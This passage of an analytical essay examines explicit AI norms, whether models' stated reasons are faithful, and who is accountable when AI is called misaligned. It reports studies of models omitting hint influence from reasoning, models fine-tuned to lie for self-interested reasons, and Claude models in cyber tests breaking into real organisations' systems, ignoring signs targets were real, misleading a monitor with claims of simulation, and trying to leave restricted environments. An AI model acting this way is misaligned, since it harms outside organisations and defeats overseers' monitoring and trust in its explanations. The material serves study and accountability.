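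Norm avoidance is closely related to reward hacking, and it is the literal obedience that Wiener feared. Making norms explicit does not prevent it, but does help people find the cause. The exception that the taxi exploited is written in a list, so a reader who wonders why the taxi is standing still at noon can look it up. Alcaraz also proposes a remedy in which the agent learns which of its actions make an exception more likely, and the system counts it against the agent if it brings about an exception and takes advantage of it. The system does not hold an agent responsible for an exception it could not have avoided, such as when a car meets a blocked road.

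The design needs a lot of written material. The thesis describes a program that extracts exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour, but the user has to supply the norm itself. Alcaraz also points out that an earlier version of the supervisor required each party to make its reasoning explicit, and a manufacturer might not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with others.

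### Constitutions and model specifications

The norms so far were formulas or lists of rules, but most written norms are prose. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on captions from a children's comic strip about two boys, Goofus, who always misbehaves, and Gallant, who never does. The network could tell good behaviour from bad with up to 90% accuracy, and with 83% and 85% accuracy on two other collections of text. The researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games. In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by beating up an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. The standard that the network applies is stored in its weights, so nobody can read it the way they can read the comic.

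Developers of language models now do something similar with much longer texts, such as the constitution that Anthropic uses in training. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

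For a norm to be explicit, Arnold and colleagues require the system to represent it and to use it as a principle when deciding. A constitution that developers use only in training does not clearly meet either requirement. The document states the principles explicitly, but the model that answers users is a set of weights changed by training on it. If Anthropic deleted a sentence from its constitution tonight, a model it had already trained would behave the same tomorrow. The taxi would also have to learn again if its norms changed, but its supervisor would apply the new norm directly and report violations immediately.

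Developers can also put all or part of the text in front of the model while it works. This is closer to the 2017 idea, because the model then reads the norm before it acts. The text still does not constrain the model as the written rules do at the traffic junction, where the system replaces a forbidden action. Summer Yue's agent had her instruction but lost it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when Phan and colleagues told it to do its own work.

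A published text gives a forum a standard to judge by. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation of a dishonest founder, GPT-5.5 often helped him hide evidence and once reported him to his investors. Without a published standard, people could argue about which of these was the failure. Since OpenAI's guidelines recommend refusing and leaving the rest to people, a critic can point out that the model departed from its developer's stated wishes both when it helped the founder and when it reported him.

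The same results show that a model does not necessarily follow what its developer has written. *Follow the Norm* showed that training on written norms has an effect, but that a different system prompt could suppress it.

Broad values also conflict more often than narrow rules, and prose seldom gives them weights. Suppose a man tells an assistant not to mention his missed heart tablets to his daughter, and she asks whether he has been taking them. Faithfulness to his intent favours silence, honesty rules out a false answer, and care may favour telling her. Making faithfulness the foundation helps, but it does not determine how serious the danger to him must be before care takes priority. The vacuum robot's weights would give an answer that people could calculate and dispute, though it might be a bad one. Two careful readers of the prose could reach different conclusions, and so could two versions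 of the model.

### Rules with gaps

Every norm in this section leaves something out, and critics of written rules have long said this is unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, accepts this and compares the gaps to those in contracts, a problem economists and lawyers know well. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

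The argument was about reward functions to begin with, so incompleteness is no reason to prefer rewards to norms. Rewards may be worse in one respect, because economists have found that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from everything else. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. The best contract may then pay less, or nothing, for the measurable task. Similarly, the driver at the junction that had only the written rules was rewarded for speed but not for consideration, and it drove aggressively while obeying the rules.

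People manage with incomplete contracts because institutions fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or harm her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract against breaking vases.

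*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* does not recommend adding that term to the robot's instructions, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. The paper instead proposes building machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count the predicted condemnation as a cost.

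This seemed remote when the article appeared, but language models have been trained on a vast amount of text about what people condemn, and a current model would probably give the right answer about the vase in all three cases. OpenAI assumes this kind of ability when it relies on a model's judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. The ability makes the hybrid approach more practical than it was in 2017, because a short text can now cover far more situations than it lists.

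It also moves many decisions out of the text. When the worker and her employer disagree about an implied term, they can go to a court that wrote neither the contract nor the custom, and other people learn from its ruling what to expect. A model that fills a gap only predicts how such a dispute would end. If the prediction is wrong, someone has to establish what the text required and amend it if necessary. With formal norms, that person can look for the missing line, such as the exception for emergencies in the care robot's consent norm. With a constitution, the developer can add a sentence, but must retrain and retest the model to find out whether the sentence made a difference.

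## Whether a system's own account can be believed

A language model asked why it did something will nearly always give a fluent answer, but it is harder to find out whether the answer is true. Arnold and colleagues wanted an account to establish how a system makes its decisions so that people could judge whether to rely on the system, and an invented explanation would not do that.

### The moral Turing test

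In Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The moral version limits the conversation to questions of right and wrong. In 2016, two of the three 2017 authors rejected the moral version, even in a form built on scenarios in which the machine must account for its actions.

They objected that the test rewards imitation. A machine might pass by deceiving the judges, or by giving acceptable answers that it reached through poor reasoning. The test could also set too low a standard, because a machine may be capable of better conduct than the people it imitates. A care robot that never forgets a dose would get no credit for its memory, and the judges might recognize it as a machine because of it. They proposed verification instead, in which designers would build reasoning processes that people can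 inspect and that reliably indicate what the system will do.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), US adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with evaluations by people and rated GPT-4's more highly. They were judging the quality of the text, which is a poor guide to how GPT-4 reached its evaluations.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

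An account is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the act, and plausible if it convinces people or resembles the way they would reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an account can have either quality without the other.

Suppose a household robot doesn't bring a man his coffee because his calendar lists a Test match at ten, and it has mistaken the cricket match for a blood test. If it gives his daughter this reason, its account is faithful, although its reasoning is bad, and she can correct the mistake in a minute. Now suppose it tells her instead that coffee is bad for his heart, which is plausible but false. She asks his doctor, who says that coffee is fine, and she tells the robot. The next morning is the second day of the match, and the robot withholds the coffee again because nobody has corrected its actual mistake.

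Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong. Developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and models also tend to agree with their users, so their explanations often match what users expect. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that the explanations are faithful. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and they argue that it has no access to the process that led to its answer.

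### Training a model to give worse reasons

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B either on rules about fairness and cheating or on reversed versions written by GPT-5 mini. They trained each copy on 2,894 examples.

Each copy then read 1,819 new situations and wrote a rule and an action for each. Another model marked the answers against the original rules. The table gives the share it marked wrong, the closest figure in the results to a misalignment rate.

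| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on the rules | Trained on reversed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 8.5% | 16.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen | 4.8% | 17.1% | 50.4% |
| Pixtral | 46.1% | 34.2% | 66.7% |

In nearly all the wrong answers given after training on reversed rules, the action followed from the rule the model had stated. Oddly, training LLaMA on the original rules increased the share of its answers in which the rule and the action did not match, from 1.4% to 25.2%. However, the two models used as judges often disagreed about what counted as a match.

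Nguyen and colleagues also gave every version 100 dilemmas. Half were about a secret kept from a partner, and half were about an administrator who discovers that favouritism decided who was selected. Each version had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the fact, and give a reason. It did this under a neutral system prompt, one that called truth the highest good, and one that told it to protect its user and its own continued operation, lying if necessary. Two of the researchers then classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version or prompt had produced them.

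Under the neutral prompt, the original LLaMA cited safety rules or professional boundaries 40% of the time and moral principles another 40%. The copy trained on reversed rules gave reasons that were 85% self-interested. In one case, an employee named Dave was secretly mining cryptocurrency. The original model chose to reveal this, giving as its reason that honesty is the best policy. The retrained copy chose to say that Dave was running a simulation, giving as its reason the protection of his privacy and reputation.

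The prompts had just as strong an effect. Under the honesty prompt, every reason from all three versions of LLaMA cited a moral principle. Under the loyalty prompt, 85% of the original model's reasons became self-interested without any fine-tuning. The results for the other two models were less clear. The copy of Pixtral trained on reversed rules gave self-interested reasons about 65% of the time, but Pixtral was often incoherent regardless of its training. The copy of Qwen trained on reversed rules still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time under the neutral prompt.

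These percentages are based on only 20 reasons for each combination of copy and prompt, so 85% means 17 reasons. The self-interest also came partly from the instructions used to create the training data. Nguyen and colleagues had told GPT-5 mini that a reversed rule should justify behaviour as self-protection or reputation management, and the resulting data contained "protect" 1,536 times and "reputation" 1,303 times. The loyalty prompt also supplied the reasons the models then gave. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models repeat the kinds of justification people give them, but weaker evidence that training on bad conduct makes a model selfish.

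A model's stated reasons may also not be what caused its choices. Across the three models, the frequencies of selected keywords in the training data correlated with their frequencies in the models' later answers at 0.76 to 0.90. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as part of an audit trail from a justification back to its source. The trail is incomplete, because the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of training data ranked in roughly the opposite order in the answers. Even a complete trail would explain only where the wording came from. The retrained LLaMA may have learned to conceal things and, separately, to talk about reputation, in which case the concern it expressed for Dave's reputation did not cause it to lie for him.

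### What an after-the-fact reason is good for

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a stated reason may not be the real one, but treat it as evidence because it is what a forum has to judge. Their results give this some support. A developer who saw LLaMA's reasons shift from principle to self-interest would have known before release that something had gone wrong in training, whether or not those reasons caused any particular choice.

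The argument fails on correction. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", yet the man's daughter acted on one when she consulted his doctor about his heart. People cannot learn what to change from an account that has no connection to the cause of an act. Such an account can even do harm by ending the inquiry. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that people find it harder to contest an explicit, consistent justification for a harmful act than a muddled one. The copies trained on reversed rules scored higher for explicitness than those trained on the original rules.

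Herrewijnen and colleagues see a use for model explanations as arguments that people evaluate on their merits. A doctor can check a model's evidence for and against a diagnosis by examining the patient, regardless of what made the model produce that evidence. A forum that only wants to know whether an act was defensible can check an explanation in the same way. If the robot says that coffee would spoil a blood test, the daughter can find out whether there is a test and whether coffee would spoil it. But most forums also want to prevent the act from happening again, and for that they need to know what actually caused it.

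### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers can test a system's account of its decision by changing one detail of the input and checking whether the decision and the explanation change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a simple example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and judges this to be generous. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the model's decision changes. Because nothing else in the input changed, the added word must have caused the new decision, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

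Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this method to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, using six kinds of hint from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Young counted each switch as a case of influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model had acknowledged in its written reasoning that it relied on the hint.

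It did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. Young's second method searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave quite different results for some hints.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
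|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ on the professor largely because they define acknowledgement differently. If a model wrote that a professor favours B, then worked through the chemistry and settled on B, the word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor. The word search's figure is therefore closer to how often models mentioned the professor, while Claude's is closer to how often they admitted that his opinion had mattered, which is what someone questioning the model would want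 to know.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, while Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No single number can therefore measure how honest a model's reasoning is, but both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

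A user may see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and in none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but he had asked the models to select an option, not to explain what influenced them, so some of the omissions may be ordinary brevity. In either case, a forum that receives only the answers would miss most of what the reasoning discloses.

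### Whether a reason holds in the next case

If an official refuses a permit because a building is too tall, then approves one of the same height for a friend, people will doubt that height was his reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict how it will answer a similar question about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

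(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. It is evidence against the claim that they have no access to how they make those decisions.

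But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Anyone who read only the first answer would have found the principle respectable and had no reason in the text to suspect that it was not the real criterion.

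Mayne and colleagues looked for a pattern in these failures and found little sign that models were generally hiding social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. The models seemed to have trouble explaining how they used the facts that mattered most to the task.

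A model can also be asked what change to its input would have changed its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, such as a film review, and then make the smallest edit that would reverse their classification. The researchers fed the edited text back to check whether the classification changed. Larger models succeeded more often, with a gain of about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. These models came from older families, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among newer commercial models, so the gain may level off.

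Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but less likely to reverse the verdict. The prompt had made the accounts more plausible and less faithful. Trying to improve a system's explanations by asking users which ones they prefer may have the same effect.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested reasons of the form "I ruled this out because something is missing". One model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death and asked again, the model chose that film. In his main comparison, he also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When only one of the two sentences changed a model's choice, it was the one supplying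 the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one.

This effect did not clearly recur with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. In the six-option test, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile also changed the choice more often than adding it to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned, so part of the effect may come from any edit to the rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi also found that in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact that was missing according to the model, so anyone could have refuted the reason by reading the profile. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may make this error less often.

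### Evidence from inside the model

All these experiments infer the cause of a decision from behaviour. Interpretability researchers look for it in a network's internal activity, which offers a check that does not depend on the model's words. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study that used activation probing, which means training a small classifier to read information from that activity. The study found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

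If a model had already settled on its answer when it wrote the text, the text did not produce the answer. The text may still be true, just as a chess player who sees the right move at once can afterwards explain correctly why it is right. The probe shows when the model settled on its answer, but not why. Researchers get closer to a cause when they alter the model's internal activity and see its behaviour change. In work on emergent misalignment, for example, blocking one pattern of activity removed broad misbehaviour. That work identified a cause of a general tendency, whereas a forum usually asks about a single act.

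There is also no agreed standard for validating tests of whether a system's explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use substitutes that may measure different things. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma or asking the model to explain itself can change its decision.

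### Checking the four elements

Claims about what a system would have done in other circumstances are now the easiest part of its account to check. If the robot says it would have brought the coffee on a day without a test, its maker can replay the morning in simulation with the test removed. Replaying a language model's decision requires the full transcript, the same version of the model, and enough repeated trials to allow for random variation. A replay cannot confirm which alternatives the model considered at the time. Its written reasoning may list rejected options that it was never likely to choose.

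Researchers can refute a stated reason, but they cannot yet confirm that it is complete. Swapping the pedestrians refuted GPT-5.2's principle, and Young's hints exposed influences that models had not mentioned. In both cases, the researchers knew which factor to vary. The daughter would have to suspect the cricket's influence before she could test for it, and ruling out one influence does not rule out others.

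When a system cites a norm, a forum can check whether the norm exists, whether it covers the case and whether the system's decisions in similar cases are consistent with it. These checks can show that the conduct fits the norm, but not that the system followed it, because a language model could have acted the same way by habit or by imitating its training data. The account is easier to verify where a separate component applies written norms, as in the simulated taxi, whose supervisor leaves arguments that an investigator can read. The critics of the moral Turing test had asked for this kind of verification.

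Intentions remain the hardest to check. Dave's assistant said it lied to protect his privacy, but a model merely continuing text like its training data would have told the same lie and given the same explanation. Researchers could vary the case, for instance by making the truth harmless to Dave, and see whether the model still lies. That would narrow down what the model's behaviour tends to protect, but it would not establish that the model had this aim when it chose to lie.

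## Who answers when a system is called misaligned

Anthropic faced the problem of unverifiable intentions in July 2026, when it had to explain why its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers. It first said that the models had mostly believed their targets were part of a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that claim and called their conduct misaligned. The two explanations would make different people answerable for the harm, so the case is a good test of whether the word "misaligned" helps or hinders a forum trying to hold someone to account.

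### Break-ins during a test

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine on the network. Anthropic ran such exercises in environments built by Irregular, a testing company. Anthropic left out the safeguards that come with its released models to measure everything the models could do.

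On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, in which a model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

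The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but continued the attack, treating the company as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it later concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

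### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and it thought they had some reason to think that what they found was a simulation. It still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, whatever the model believed.

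On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one. Anthropic's September 9 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), treats both as misalignment. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

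| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Three incidents, six runs | Four incidents, seven runs |
| Main description | Closer to an operational failure | Misaligned conduct, with a configuration error as the proximate cause |
| Why the models attacked | In most cases, they believed the targets were simulated | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
| The model that stopped | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it |

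Anthropic changed its description after running experiments. Its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was Claude's own statements.

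These experiments undermine the July explanation but do not establish what the model believed. Evidence from inside the network only weakly suggested a gap between its statements and its internal state, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A forum does not need to answer that question, because it is enough to know that stronger signs that the situation was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did.

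The basic facts about the test environment stayed the same. In September, Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### One event, several people to ask

The incidents look different depending on which part of them one describes.

| Description | What happened | Who should explain it |
|---|---|---|
| What the models did | They entered outside systems, and at least two continued despite strong signs that these were real | Anthropic, which trained them |
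| What Anthropic told them | They were in a simulation without internet access, with no limits on where to look for the secret | Anthropic, which wrote the prompt |
| What the testing partner set up | The environment had an open connection, and one fictional company shared its name with a real one | Irregular, and Anthropic for its part in the misunderstanding about internet access |
| What Anthropic failed to notice | Nobody there found the open connection before the tests or the break-ins soon after them | Anthropic, which supervised the tests |

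The prompt needed a rule but contained a description, "You do not have internet access", which was false and gave no guidance to a model that found a connection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not a connection exists. It also asks them to list the permitted targets and to confirm that every exercise has a solution, since a model that cannot reach its intended target is more likely to look elsewhere.

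A better prompt might have prevented the attacks by Opus 4.7. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5's conduct is harder to blame on the prompt, because it hardly changed when the model had strong evidence that its surroundings were real.

Closer supervision might not have been enough. Anthropic monitored its internal agents, but it usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had ended. When it later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled it. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

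The word used to describe an incident can shift the blame for it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that a misunderstanding left the environment online and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". An escape would have been the models' doing, but if the environment was online all along, responsibility may lie with whoever should have checked it.

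Anthropic wrote all three accounts of its own conduct and did not name the organisations its models had entered. Irregular told Axios that it was still conducting its own investigation and appreciated Anthropic's transparency. For an outside judgement, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators may read transcripts from before and after the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This makes METR a forum in Bovens's sense, though the only consequence it can threaten is bad publicity.

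### The charge of evasion

Smart and colleagues argue that the field's technical focus and its picture of misaligned AI as a danger to human survival help the companies that build and deploy AI to evade accountability. They cite a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. According to a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the paper argues that people trying to build artificial general intelligence use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. The summary does not mention misalignment, so Smart and colleagues appear to have applied a broader complaint to misalignment.

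The extension is plausible because, if the danger lies in the machine's values, the company that studies those values seems to be protecting the public, and people may forget that it also built the machine. They may also come to see its employees' recent decisions as a long-term research problem. Smart and colleagues prefer to treat failures as the result of ordinary choices about design, data, computing power and how companies offer access to their models.

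Calling a system "aligned" can also take the place of accounting for how it behaves. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give access to its archives, and that it chose them because the company claimed its training method made them value-aligned. Nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a similar complaint at a hearing on September 30, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he objected to companies that describe their products as out of control and also avoid responsibility for the harm. He said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, so one can accept his objection and still take the most serious risks of AI seriously.

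Anthropic's case fits the objection poorly in one respect. Its July account was more convenient for a developer, because it made the models' mistake look understandable and attributed it to a misunderstanding with another company. Calling the models misaligned brought the inquiry back to Anthropic, because Anthropic, not Irregular, had trained them.

In the September report, Anthropic calls alignment "unsettled science" and says that nobody yet knows how to find every such failure before release, which it gives as a reason for the whole industry to slow down together. This may well be true, but Nissenbaum warned that developers escape blame by presenting errors as inevitable, and a company that chooses to build a system it cannot fully test also has to answer for that choice.

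OpenAI's wording is a clearer example of the problem. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which describes the models' actions but no person's. OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident, but someone who read only that phrase would not know whom to question.

### Judging the whole system

In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung of the RAND Corporation criticize the habit of asking whether a single machine is aligned. They cite the 2017 paper by Arnold and colleagues as one of the works that defined the problem. In their view, the goal is a fair or just system of people, institutions and machines, which even perfect machines would not guarantee.

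The first example is a tool for flagging high-risk cases in child welfare. It was more accurate than the previous method, but caseworkers overrode its estimates more often than was justified. An audit of the tool alone would have found an improvement but missed why children did not get the full benefit.

Osoba and colleagues recommend mapping the points at which a person or an algorithm makes a decision. In US criminal justice, risk scores can influence detention before trial, sentencing, treatment in prison and parole. If a man spends too long in prison, several scores and several officials' use of them may have played a part. With even a rough map, investigators can start to work out which parts of the system contributed to the error, a task computer scientists call credit assignment.

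Irregular's environment, Anthropic's training, the prompt, the monitoring and the outside organisations' own defences all played a part in the Claude incidents, and a change at any of several of these points might have prevented the harm. Each party can therefore truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without someone else's mistake, and an investigator looking for a single cause is likely to settle on the first one they examine.

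This approach can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is responsible, as happened after the Ariane 5 explosion. A map records who made which decision, but people must separately settle what those decision-makers owed one another. Osoba and colleagues also concede that researchers, themselves included, often return to using such maps to pick out individual algorithms for auditing.

Their proposal for redress avoids some of this difficulty. They suggest oversight and compensation procedures that assume machines are imperfect. Anthropic could then compensate the organisations for their losses at once, without waiting for an agreed theory of what Mythos 5 believed, and settle Irregular's share later.

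### What the word can admit

Calling a product misaligned can be an admission that it is defective. Anthropic traced the biased reasoning to a decision by its own staff, who had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version practised on exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as tasks it could not legitimately finish and should abandon. The second was trained without these exercises, which staff suspected of making the model lazy, and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions.

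The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake made with imperfect information. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

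Anthropic found no single root cause, and the scores come from simulated scenarios that another model graded. But anyone investigating only the faulty connection would have had no reason to examine this decision, which is the kind of design choice Smart and colleagues want people to look at. A model's misaligned conduct and its developer's bad decision can be two descriptions of the same fault, one of what the model does and the other of how it came to do it.

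Another reply to the evasion objection is that some harms arise from what a model pursues, which better arrangements around the model would not change. A separate incident at AISI is an example, since AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and no faulty connection was to blame. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model failed at its assigned task and then tried, unsuccessfully, to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In AISI's later investigation, the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and attacked anyway.

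When Anthropic replayed that run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time under similar conditions. Because the conditions were similar, most of the difference must come from the models. Anthropic found a similar spread when it tested whether models would try to leave a restricted environment during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A company that repaired its test environment but kept using Mythos 5 would still have the more dangerous model.

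An admission of this kind can expose a developer to blame. Anthropic wrote that it had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes about each model's abilities and risks. It offered this as evidence that the incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment. A lawyer for one of the affected organisations could use the same statement to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen the danger.

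### Liability without a theory of values

A court can decide who must pay for harm without deciding whether a system's values were good. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that because nobody can sue or punish an AI agent, the law has to find a person or company to hold responsible. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In 2024, Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

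Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require intent. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally entering a computer without authorisation. On both the July and September accounts, nobody at Anthropic appears to have intended the break-ins. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's position in its headline: an AI agent cannot violate hacking law, but "you might". Johnson (2026) warns in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not give a clear answer.

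Negligence does not require intent. In *Panel*, her report on a discussion among legal and technology experts in Washington, Keith (2026) explains that a claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and that the failure caused the injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the audience that lawyers will pursue a company rather than its model.

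Both of Anthropic's accounts could support such a claim. The July account describes an open connection that nobody checked, and the September one adds the choice between two versions of Mythos 5. A claimant might well prefer to rely on the unchecked connection, because it is easier to persuade a judge that a company should have tested a network connection than that it should have kept certain training exercises.

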